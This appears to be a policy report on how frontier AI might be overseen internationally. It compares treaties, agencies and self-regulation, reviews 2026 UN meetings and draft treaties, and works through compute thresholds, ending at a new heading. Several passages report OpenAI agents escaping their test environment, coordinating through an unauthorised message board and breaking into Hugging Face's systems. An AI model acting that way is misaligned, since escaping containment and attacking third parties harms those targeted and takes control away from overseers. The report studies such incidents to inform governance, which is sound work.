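# International Oversight of Frontier AI: Treaty, Agency or Self-Regulatory Body

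## What an international overseer would do, and what exists now

International oversight of frontier AI means that a body answering to more than one country supervises the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems that companies build on them. No body does this worldwide. Governments, AI companies and researchers proposed plans for one in 2026, but they disagree about its form. Some want a treaty, a written agreement that is binding under international law on the states that ratify it. Others want a permanent intergovernmental agency with its own staff, budget and powers. Another possibility is a self-regulatory body, in which the companies and public bodies that train frontier models (the developers) set rules for one another and enforce them.

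All of these plans assume that national law alone will not be enough. That assumption has serious opponents, including the government of the United States, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters.

### Why national rules might not be enough

A developer can train a model in one country and sell access to it in most others on the same day. If the developer also publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, and no government can recall the copies. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November, concludes that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The inclusion of international organisations suggests that a new agency would not be enough by itself.

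Frontier AI developers are based in very few countries. Reuters, in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), called the United States and China the two dominant players. They are the main host states, meaning the states where developers or their main data centres are located. Other countries face risks from AI systems that are governed by the host states' laws. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a public database of Australian health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia can object, and perhaps prosecute, but no Australian inspector has the right to enter OpenAI and examine how it trained and tested the agent.

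A state that makes its developers test for months before each release may also see them fall behind developers in a rival state with looser rules. The European Union raised a similar concern at the United Nations. As Digital Watch reported in *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*, it asked for more compatible rules to prevent regulatory arbitrage, the practice of moving work to wherever the rules are loosest.

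How much an overseer could do about this depends on what the competing states want. Suppose two host states each choose between strict and lax rules. If both would most like everyone to be strict, and would go lax only for fear that the other will, they have what game theorists call an assurance problem. Reliable information about the other side's conduct may then be nearly enough to hold an agreement together. If each would instead prefer to be lax while the other is strict, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Good information then only exposes cheating, so the agreement also needs penalties severe enough to deter it.

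*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, hears the American president treating victory over China as the only thing that matters. If Støre is right, the assurance model is too hopeful. But Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council in September that countries which compete and dislike each other have cooperated before when a powerful new technology appeared. At the same meeting, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio denied that the companies are trapped in a race. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the argument: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

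### The case for leaving it to national law

The concentration of frontier training can also support the case against an international body. If nearly all of it happens in a handful of states, their legislatures can regulate nearly all of it, backed by courts, subpoenas and police that no international organisation has. States without developers also have some leverage, because they can set conditions for selling models in their markets. National rules are quicker to write and amend than a treaty, which matters when models change every few months, and a mistake in one country's rules does not bind other countries.

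Two permanent members of the Security Council take positions of this kind, for different reasons. Russia's deputy representative accepted that humans must keep control of AI but wanted each state to decide on the controls itself, and any international dialogue to be inclusive, consensual and between governments, according to 尚 and 谭's report for the Xinhua news agency, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). The United States goes further. At a summit in India earlier in the year, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any global governance of AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* (2026). He later told the Security Council that rapid progress at the frontier is no reason to pause.

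The weak point in the national case is that host states may not do what they are able to do. A host state collects most of the income from its developers but bears only part of the harm, so it may prefer looser rules than the rest of the world would choose. The conditions other countries set for selling in their markets don't fully close this gap. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. A foreign rule about which products may be sold would not have applied to that test.

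The two camps are closer in practice than their speeches suggest. Although the Paris Declaration refers to shared risk, it has developers follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Hardly anyone proposes replacing national regulators, and the dispute is over what international oversight, if any, to add above them.

### Three forms, four questions

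Four questions separate the forms: whom the arrangement binds, who makes the rules, who checks, and what follows a breach.

| | Treaty | Agency | Self-regulatory body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The states that ratify it. It reaches developers only through the laws those states pass. | Its member states, and developers as far as the members let it deal with them directly | The firms that join |
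| Who makes the rules? | States, by negotiation | A governing body of member states, usually working from drafts by the agency's staff | The firms or a board they choose, sometimes with a government supervisor's approval |
| Who checks? | The states themselves, unless the treaty names an inspector | The agency's inspectors, or outside auditors it recognises | The body's own staff, or auditors it appoints |
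| What follows a breach? | Protest, loss of treaty benefits, countermeasures, or a case before a tribunal | An adverse report, loss of a certificate, or referral to the member states | A fine, suspension or expulsion |

The first row causes the most confusion. A treaty on frontier AI would bind governments, not companies. If the United States ratified one, it would have to pass and enforce a law that binds OpenAI. Every treaty commitment that concerns developers therefore depends on a national legislature and a national regulator, and either can stall it. A self-regulatory body deals with the firms directly. Its weakness is in the last row, because expulsion deters a firm only if the firm loses something by being outside. Governments can create that loss by making membership a condition of doing business.

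A treaty, an agency and a self-regulatory body can be combined. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that created an agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors visit chemical plants. A treaty on AI could do the same. It could also oblige each host state to make its developers join a self-regulatory body, with an agency checking that body's work. Founding an agency takes a legal act, usually a treaty, so the two are often not alternatives. The founders have to decide how much to write into the founding text, which is slow to change, and how much to leave to the people who will run the body.

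### The tasks

Whatever its form, an overseer would have some or all of five jobs.

An international overseer would set standards for what developers must test for, how they must test, and what results are acceptable. Without common methods, two laboratories can test the same model and report figures that nobody can compare. The signatories in Paris promised to work on a common framework for evaluation and risk management, with particular attention to cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control over the models.

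An international overseer would verify compliance, which means checking, by inspection or technical means, that a state or a developer does what it has promised. It would examine a developer's models, records and safeguards. It would also check whether a state enforces its own laws and whether it hosts a training run that it has not declared, which is closer to arms control.

The overseer would also accredit auditors, which are outside organisations that examine a developer's models, controls or safety claims and report their findings. Accreditation formally recognises that an auditor is competent and independent enough for its findings to be accepted. The overseer could do all the examining with its own staff, but it would have to compete with developers to hire them. If it relies on outside auditors, somebody has to decide which ones qualify.

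An overseer would also receive incident reports. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm, as defined by the rule in question. The definition matters because a loose one would bring in too many trivial reports, while a tight one would leave near misses unreported.

Finally, the overseer would convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. A threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model becomes dangerous in some new way, for instance by being able to guide a non-expert through making a pathogen. This job depends on the others, because somebody must already have agreed on the test, run it and passed on the result, including for models that a developer uses internally and has not released. Convening states would not by itself stop anything, and they may not reach a decision.

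These five do not include licensing. A licensing body could forbid a developer to train or release a model without permission. This power is much stronger than any of the others, and few participants in the September debates at the United Nations were ready to ask for it.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Under the founding resolution, the panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Their annual report is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Dialogue is a forum where governments and others compare practices and discuss cooperation. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

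The panel may gather and judge evidence and publish its findings, but it may not inspect a developer, demand documents, set a binding standard or order anything to stop. The Dialogue may discuss those findings but may not bind the states that attend. Latvia's foreign minister, speaking for the European Union at the launch in September 2025, called the start of the Dialogue a milestone in international cooperation (European Union, 2025). The Dialogue held its first working session in Geneva in the summer of 2026. All 193 member states were invited, and the panel's first report informed the talks, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

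Publishing gives the panel real but soft power. In September 2026, as the General Assembly opened, the panel issued a brief describing how the OpenAI agents had got out of their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board before the attack on Hugging Face. But both companies had already published accounts of the episode. If they had kept quiet, the panel would have had no right to ask for the logs.

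Other arrangements that cover part of an overseer's role include a network of government AI security institutes that test models, a White House accord with developers, and the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. The Center on International Cooperation describes cooperation as moving on three tracks at once: a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents, coalitions of like-minded states, and UN processes open to everyone.

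### The joint statement of 22 September 2026

The like-minded states issued a short joint statement in the week world leaders gathered in New York. Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, started the statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which appeared on 21 September with signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that 21 countries had signed by the next day, when the Dutch government published it. The statement stayed open for more leaders to join.

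It makes three requests, each to a different audience:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and strengthen transparency, which includes sharing reports of serious safety incidents. They should also see that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
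3. UN member states should build on the international mechanisms they have and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed.

The third request covers three of the five tasks, but in cautious terms. The signatories would *explore* creating an institution, which commits nobody to creating it. The institution would *enable* verification, which might mean employing its own inspectors or only agreeing on methods for others to use. The statement does not mention accreditation, although the phrase "qualified evaluators" implies that someone decides who qualifies. It also does not specify what form the institution would take. An institution that sets standards and convenes states sounds most like an agency, but the statement mentions neither a treaty to found it nor a penalty for ignoring it.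 Similarly, the first request asks companies for "mandatory" testing without naming any law that would require it.

The signatories included Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada, Anthony Albanese of Australia, Pedro Sánchez of Spain, Lawrence Wong of Singapore and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Most of the rest were European, but the leaders of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan also signed, as did ministers from Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Carney has made a similar proposal for a global "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints.

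The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. The signatories could build an institution, but without the United States and China, the main hosts of frontier AI companies, it would have no authority over the companies that prompted it. Some of the six were not hostile to the idea, though. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, and France was about to raise the subject at the Security Council.

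### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France held the Council's presidency for September and used it to call a ministerial briefing, the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the Council had jurisdiction because AI spreads expertise that people can use to cause harm in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. Four people from outside government spoke: Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of their requests.

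Bengio's proposals were the most demanding. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he told the members that developers admit their products pose catastrophic risks and have no convincing technical answer to them. He called for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared mechanism for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. According to *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), he also called for governments to license frontier AI as they license nuclear power. National regulators license nuclear reactors, while the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes safety standards and inspects for the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Licensing AI the same way would leave the power to refuse a license with the host states.

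Altman asked for common standards to measure capabilities and assess risks, systems to report and classify incidents quickly and accurately, and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share vulnerabilities. He also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and control them. Xinhua's account mentions no outside body that would judge this evidence, but Altman did tell the Council that laboratories in San Francisco cannot make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters.

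Amodei's list began with narrow, treaty-like agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The next item was evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models and confirm that others keep their commitments. The last item combined global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control with a system for notifying others of incidents that matter to global security.

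Delangue, whose company had been the target in July, wanted stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, and suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Delangue mainly feared an imbalance of power between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and proposed more open-source AI as a remedy.

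All four wanted better incident reporting, so an overseer would most likely begin there. They disagree about who should see the reports. Altman's secure channels would carry sensitive details to a selected group, whereas Delangue wanted the traces to reach the wider community of defenders. Both have a point, since a trace that helps a defender fix a vulnerability can also show an attacker where it is. They disagree more deeply about licensing. Only Bengio is reported as asking for it, and it fits poorly with Delangue's programme, because a licence that only a rich company can afford would concentrate AI in a few hands, which is what Delangue worries about. Amodei came closest to describing an inspecting agency but did not ask for one by name. None of the four is reported as proposing that developers supervise themselves.

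The governments disagreed more than the speakers did. France's foreign minister urged states to write rules together within the UN and to build a global mechanism for governing AI. Kratsios replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The UN Charter requires nine votes and no veto from a permanent member for a binding Council resolution, so while the United States holds that position, the Council can do little about frontier AI beyond hearing briefings.

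France carried on outside the Council with the Paris Declaration of 9 November. Britain, Japan and France, three of September's absentees, signed it. So did nine developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, whereas no developers had signed at either New York event. The companies committed to disclosing the capabilities and known risks of their models and to building mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training and internal use. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

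The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the answers to the four questions support that view. The declaration is not legally binding. National authorities set the rules, and independent evaluators, whom developers will support only "where appropriate", carry out the checks. The declaration does not specify what follows a breach. Incident reports were the one thing all four speakers had asked the Security Council for, but in the text from the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories only recognise the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

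## Writing a treaty that binds states

A treaty would make promises like those in the Paris Declaration legally binding. Negotiators first agree on a text, governments sign it, and each state then ratifies it under its own constitution, which in the United States normally requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. Until then, a signatory's main duty is to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

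Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that the AI companies' own warnings demand urgent international legal work. Some draft text already exists, in enough detail to show where the problems are.

### The clauses

A scope clause says what the treaty covers, and an AI treaty could cover models, training runs, chips or research. Chips are the easiest to count. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The agreement would build on existing export controls. A scope clause can also exclude most of the important activities. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is binding, but its parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security,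 and it mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use. A model that a developer runs only internally could fall under either exception.

Because a treaty binds states, it has to cover both what a state may not do itself and what it must stop others from doing. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no party may make chemical weapons, and each must also pass a law making it a crime for anyone on its territory to do so. National law can lag well behind ratification, as it did in the United States, which ratified in April 1997 but passed its implementing law only in October 1998. An AI treaty could set a deadline for national legislation and a minimum penalty, so that a state could not ratify without restricting its developers.

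Some duties would start only at a threshold, and any threshold for AI will need frequent changes, so the amendment clause matters more here than in most treaties. By default, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, so a state can avoid a stricter limit by doing nothing. After a few rounds of amendments, the parties may be bound by different rules. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, avoids this problem for chemicals already on its list. A two-thirds majority that meets some further conditions can tighten the limit on a listed chemical, and the new limit binds even the parties that voted against it. Few governments would readily accept such a rule for frontier AI, but a treaty without something like it would be out of date soon after it entered into force.

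Most arms-control treaties let a state leave. The NPT requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that have put the state's supreme interests at risk. Three months may be long enough for a large training run, so an AI treaty would need longer notice, or a rule that chips a state acquired as a member stay under monitoring after it leaves.

The clause on breach is the hardest to write. Under the general law of treaties, a serious breach allows the other parties, if they all agree, to suspend or end the treaty. This remedy suits a limit on training poorly, because it frees everyone else to do what the treaty forbade. The drafters need a penalty that hurts the violator but keeps the limit in force. The Montreal Protocol restricts its parties' trade in the listed chemicals with states outside it. An AI treaty could restrict trade in advanced chips in the same way,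 since very few companies can make them.

### One complete treaty, or a framework and protocols

A complete treaty puts all these clauses, including the numbers, into one text. A framework convention sets only the aims and the rules for meetings, reporting and voting. The hard limits come later in protocols, which states ratify separately.

Agreeing a framework convention first and a binding protocol later worked quickly for the ozone layer. States adopted the Vienna Convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later, and the protocol was in force by 1989. The same approach worked much less well for the climate. The framework convention dates from 1992, but its first protocol with binding targets, agreed in Kyoto, entered into force only in 2005. It set targets only for richer countries, and the United States never became a party. Frontier AI resembles both cases. As with ozone-depleting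 chemicals, there are few producers, and states outside a treaty can be cut off from a key input. But a state that limits its AI developers gives up far more than one that replaces its refrigerants, and it has no substitute to switch to.

The main argument for a framework is that states which cannot yet agree on a numerical threshold can still agree to meet, share data and build up the expertise to choose one. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others have proposed a framework convention, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) includes in its review of treaty proposals. It uses levels of risk instead of fixed quantities. Only a joint international laboratory could develop AI above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop it above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed. Somebody would still have to define those levels in figures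 that an inspector can check, most likely in a protocol.

A framework also lets a government take credit for ratifying the easy part without ever accepting a protocol. A single text makes that harder because it can tie benefits to burdens. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, and in return the treaty recognised their right to share in peaceful nuclear technology. An AI treaty might offer access to chips and models in return for inspections. If inspections and access were in separate protocols, a state could join one and skip the other.

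### A ban on building superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley draft the articles of such a treaty and comment on each. They think developers are not on track to ensure that AI much smarter than humans is safe before they build it. Their treaty would therefore stop the race to superintelligence, for decades if necessary, rather than regulate it.

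The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could test for. The parties would therefore presume that anyone who trains a model without authorisation and over the treaty's limits was trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would then have to prove only that the developer broke a limit.

The limits count floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a computer does while it trains a model. The agreement prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. For models that predate the agreement, the limit on further training is 10²³. This limit is lower because of open models, whose weights are public. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and many of them were open. A treaty can't stop people from using those open models, but it might stop them from making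 large improvements to them.

Training runs below 10²² operations need no permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a state must report the run in advance, hand over the training code and give supervised access to the data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must each approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list.

Counting operations only helps if the location of the chips is known, so the draft requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to sit in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Owners may keep their chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyists would be affected. The threshold also fits the training limits because, by the draft's arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴.

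The research ban is the most controversial part of the draft. Better algorithms let a developer get the same ability from less computation, so a cap on computation alone would gradually become less effective. The draft therefore bans research that advances general AI towards superintelligence, and research that would help people evade verification, but allows narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. States would interview them, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. The ban is surely the hardest duty in the draft to check, because a new training method may fit in a notebook and wouldn't draw the power that satellites can help to detect at a data centre.

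The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a council of 15 states that decided mostly by majority. In both versions, the head of the technical staff can immediately change a threshold for the agreement's limits in an emergency, for thirty days. In the later version, the change then lapses unless both countries approve it, so either could block an update that the technical staff considered urgent.

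Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement has drawbacks. It would give up some benefits of more capable AI, cede the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also create tools, such as the tracking of researchers, that an authoritarian government could abuse, although they think the present course is worse in that respect. They also worry that a state that withdrew could restart quickly because the chips would still exist. The limits depend on progress needing very large training runs, which might stop being true. They saw early signs of this change in OpenAI's o-series models, which get better answers by computing for longer after training.

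Scher and colleagues also admit that the political will is missing. They repeated this in the version they published in July 2026, along with the warning that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. As a partial answer, they suggest introducing the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, and they expect separate agreements to cover different parts of the text.

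### A treaty that applies only above a threshold

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a milder "conditional AI safety treaty". Its duties begin when a training run passes a compute threshold. Auditors then examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes (some now called security institutes) oversees the audits. The institutes can pause development only if they find the risk unacceptable.

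*US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* argues for a treaty that would leave AI development alone until models come too close to being able to cause global threats. The treaty would bring China into the institutes' network, which now excludes it. Governments would make developers cooperate by controlling access to computing power. Beijing would have a reason to sign because these controls would apply equally to both countries, unlike the hardware controls that one side now imposes on the other.

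The conditional treaty's great advantage over a ban is that a government that considers the danger remote gives up little by joining. Its weak point is that it depends on a finding from evaluation, which Scholefield and colleagues themselves report is an immature science. Small changes to the wording of a prompt can alter the results, and the UK's institute said in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe. They also discuss an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology falls far short of helping a novice make a weapon.

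Many audits would therefore end without a clear answer, and the treaty has to specify what happens then. Righetti wants tests that would persuade anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose own treaty proposals appear in the review, think developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety. After an unclear audit, training would continue if the institutes had to prove danger, but stop if the developer had to prove safety. This choice could matter more than where negotiators set the threshold. Since nobody can yet prove safety with much confidence, putting the burden on developers would in practice bring the conditional treaty close to the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues.

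Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that it is possible to constrain both the development and the deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. That is quite a demanding test for a treaty clause. A duty to declare every cluster above a certain size passes, but a duty to "develop AI responsibly" fails. The test would also suit rules made by an agency or a national regulator. Their companion piece, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argues that states would accept such constraints because mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. That is plausible if the two governments face an assurance problem, but if they face a prisoner's dilemma, the treaty will need penalties as well as verification.

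### Working out a compute threshold

Nearly all of these proposals use training compute as a trigger because it can be estimated before training starts. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that in advance.

The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, each parameter takes about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens therefore needs

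6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is a large run but far smaller than the largest, which had reached about 5 × 10²⁶ by 2025. The proposed rules differ widely in how they would treat it. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹, in a treaty by Miotti and Wasil, to 10²⁵, from the campaign group PauseAI. A draft by Tolga Bilge sets two thresholds, with a joint laboratory for runs above 10²³ and a complete ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

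| Rule or proposal | Threshold (operations) | Consequence above it | Example run relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 10²² | Inspectors must approve the run | 1,200 times over |
| Bilge, joint laboratory | 10²³ | Only an international laboratory may develop the model | 120 times over |
| Scher and colleagues, prohibition | 10²⁴ | Nobody may train the model | 12 times over |
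| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | 10²⁵ | The developer has extra safety duties | 1.2 times over |
| Bilge, complete ban | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Nobody may train the model | About half the limit |

The same model would be illegal under one text and subject only to extra duties under another. The result also depends on how parameters are counted, because many recent models use only a fraction of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ with the smaller figure, which agrees with the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, and 6 × 10²⁵ with the larger, eighteen times as much. Only the smaller figure reflects the work done, so a treaty that relied on the formula would have to specify the number of parameters used for each token. Developers can also calculate at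 lower numerical precision, so the draft by Scher and colleagues counts either the raw number of operations or the equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

A fixed limit also permits more capable models as training grows more efficient. Scher and colleagues take their rate from a March 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which found that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3ᵗ operations after *t* years, or 4 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.3 × 10²⁴ after two. That number would fall below the EU's threshold in about two months and below the 10²⁴ prohibition after two years and three months. Anyone with an approved list of techniques and the agreement of two inspectors could then train an equally capable model. After six and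 a half years, doing so would take fewer than 10²² operations and require no permission.

These dates depend heavily on the rate. The computation needed to train the model would stay above 10²⁴ for about three and a half years if it only halved each year, but for thirteen months if it fell tenfold each year. The study's data run only from 2012 to 2023, and AI systems that speed up the research could push the rate higher. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and others estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2.

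A fixed limit on chip clusters likewise soon loses its effect if algorithms keep getting more efficient. To keep the attainable ability constant, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. The treaty would soon have to police ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues call morally undesirable even if possible. Their research ban is meant to prevent this by slowing the efficiency gains.

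Others would revise the compute threshold over time. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet at least once a year to revise it, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest a revision every couple of months. A treaty that needed fresh ratifications for each change could not keep to either timetable, so the threshold belongs in an annex that a vote can change. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends using the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. That suits the conditional treaty better than the ban. If the threshold catches a few harmless models, the conditional treaty takes up some auditors' time, whereas the ban stops useful work. But a threshold used as a filter also has to be lowered over time, or dangerous models will eventually fall below it.

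### The record of arms-control treaties

The most obvious objection to a treaty is that it would take too long. The NPT moved quickly by treaty standards, yet the United States put a draft before a disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1965 and the treaty did not enter into force until March 1970. Negotiators on chemical weapons formed a working group in 1980, but their convention did not open for signature until 1993 or enter into force until 1997. At the rate that Scher and colleagues use, the computation needed for a given ability would fall about 150-fold in the time the NPT took, so any computation limit in the first draft would be obsolete by the time the treaty entered into force.

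Advocates can answer with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks, and the treaty was in force within three months. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments the year before. But they had been discussing a ban since 1958, so much of the work was already done, and they reached agreement partly by leaving out underground tests, which were hard to detect. The value of that early work is the best justification for writing AI treaties that nobody will sign yet. Scher and colleagues say they want measures ready for when leaders decide to act.

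North Korea shows what can go wrong with an exit clause. It used its years in the NPT to build up a nuclear industry and left when that suited it. It joined in 1985, gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, and claimed that it had to give only the one remaining day of notice. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

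Scher and colleagues reply that the NPT still did a lot of good. It has 191 parties and probably kept down the number of nuclear powers, even though India, Pakistan and Israel acquired the weapons outside it. This is a fair defence of the NPT but a weaker one for their own treaty, because they believe that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could be as dangerous as a full nuclear war. By that standard, a treaty that failed four times would not be good enough. Their draft therefore reserves the larger chip clusters for its parties and lets them escalate from sanctions to disrupting a project by other means. That last step raises the possibility of force between nuclear powers and would be hard to get through any legislature.

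The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention while remaining a party to it. It signed in 1972 and soon afterwards greatly expanded a secret weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. The convention had no inspectors, and a state that suspected a breach could complain only to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

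Treaty advocates conclude that the convention needed inspections, and later treaties support that view. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declared 97 production plants and have verifiably destroyed most of them. The START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. For AI, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, even on pessimistic assumptions, though some agreements would require major investment in equipment. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group from both countries and elsewhere, argues that verification could let the two governments cooperate on a wider range of risks.

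The reply is strong only for big data centres. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. If research continued, efficiency gains would move dangerous training to small sites, and biological weapons laboratories are small too. An AI treaty might therefore resemble the chemical convention at first and the biological one years later.

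None of this helps if the main host states don't want a treaty. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) rejects the idea outright, starting from the point that governments are investing in AI because it could greatly increase their power. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that a deal is possible, but that China will never sign one that keeps it permanently in second place. The United States would have to offer mutual limits and threaten to slow China down if it refused. That threat could also convince Beijing that the United States had always wanted to hold it back.

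Some people who want international limits would start with domestic law. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *How to pace the US frontier* with proposals for American law. They argue that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and fewer secrets to steal. A treaty binds developers only through national law in any case. If the United States passed such a law first, negotiators could ask it to promise to keep an existing rule, which is easier to get through the Senate than a new one.

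## Setting up an agency that inspects and certifies

A treaty needs somebody to check that its parties comply. Governments that want permanent staff for this have two established models, and plans for an AI agency borrow from both. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, sends its own inspectors into nuclear plants. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), in Montreal, leaves the oversight of airlines to national authorities and audits those authorities.

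### How the IAEA works

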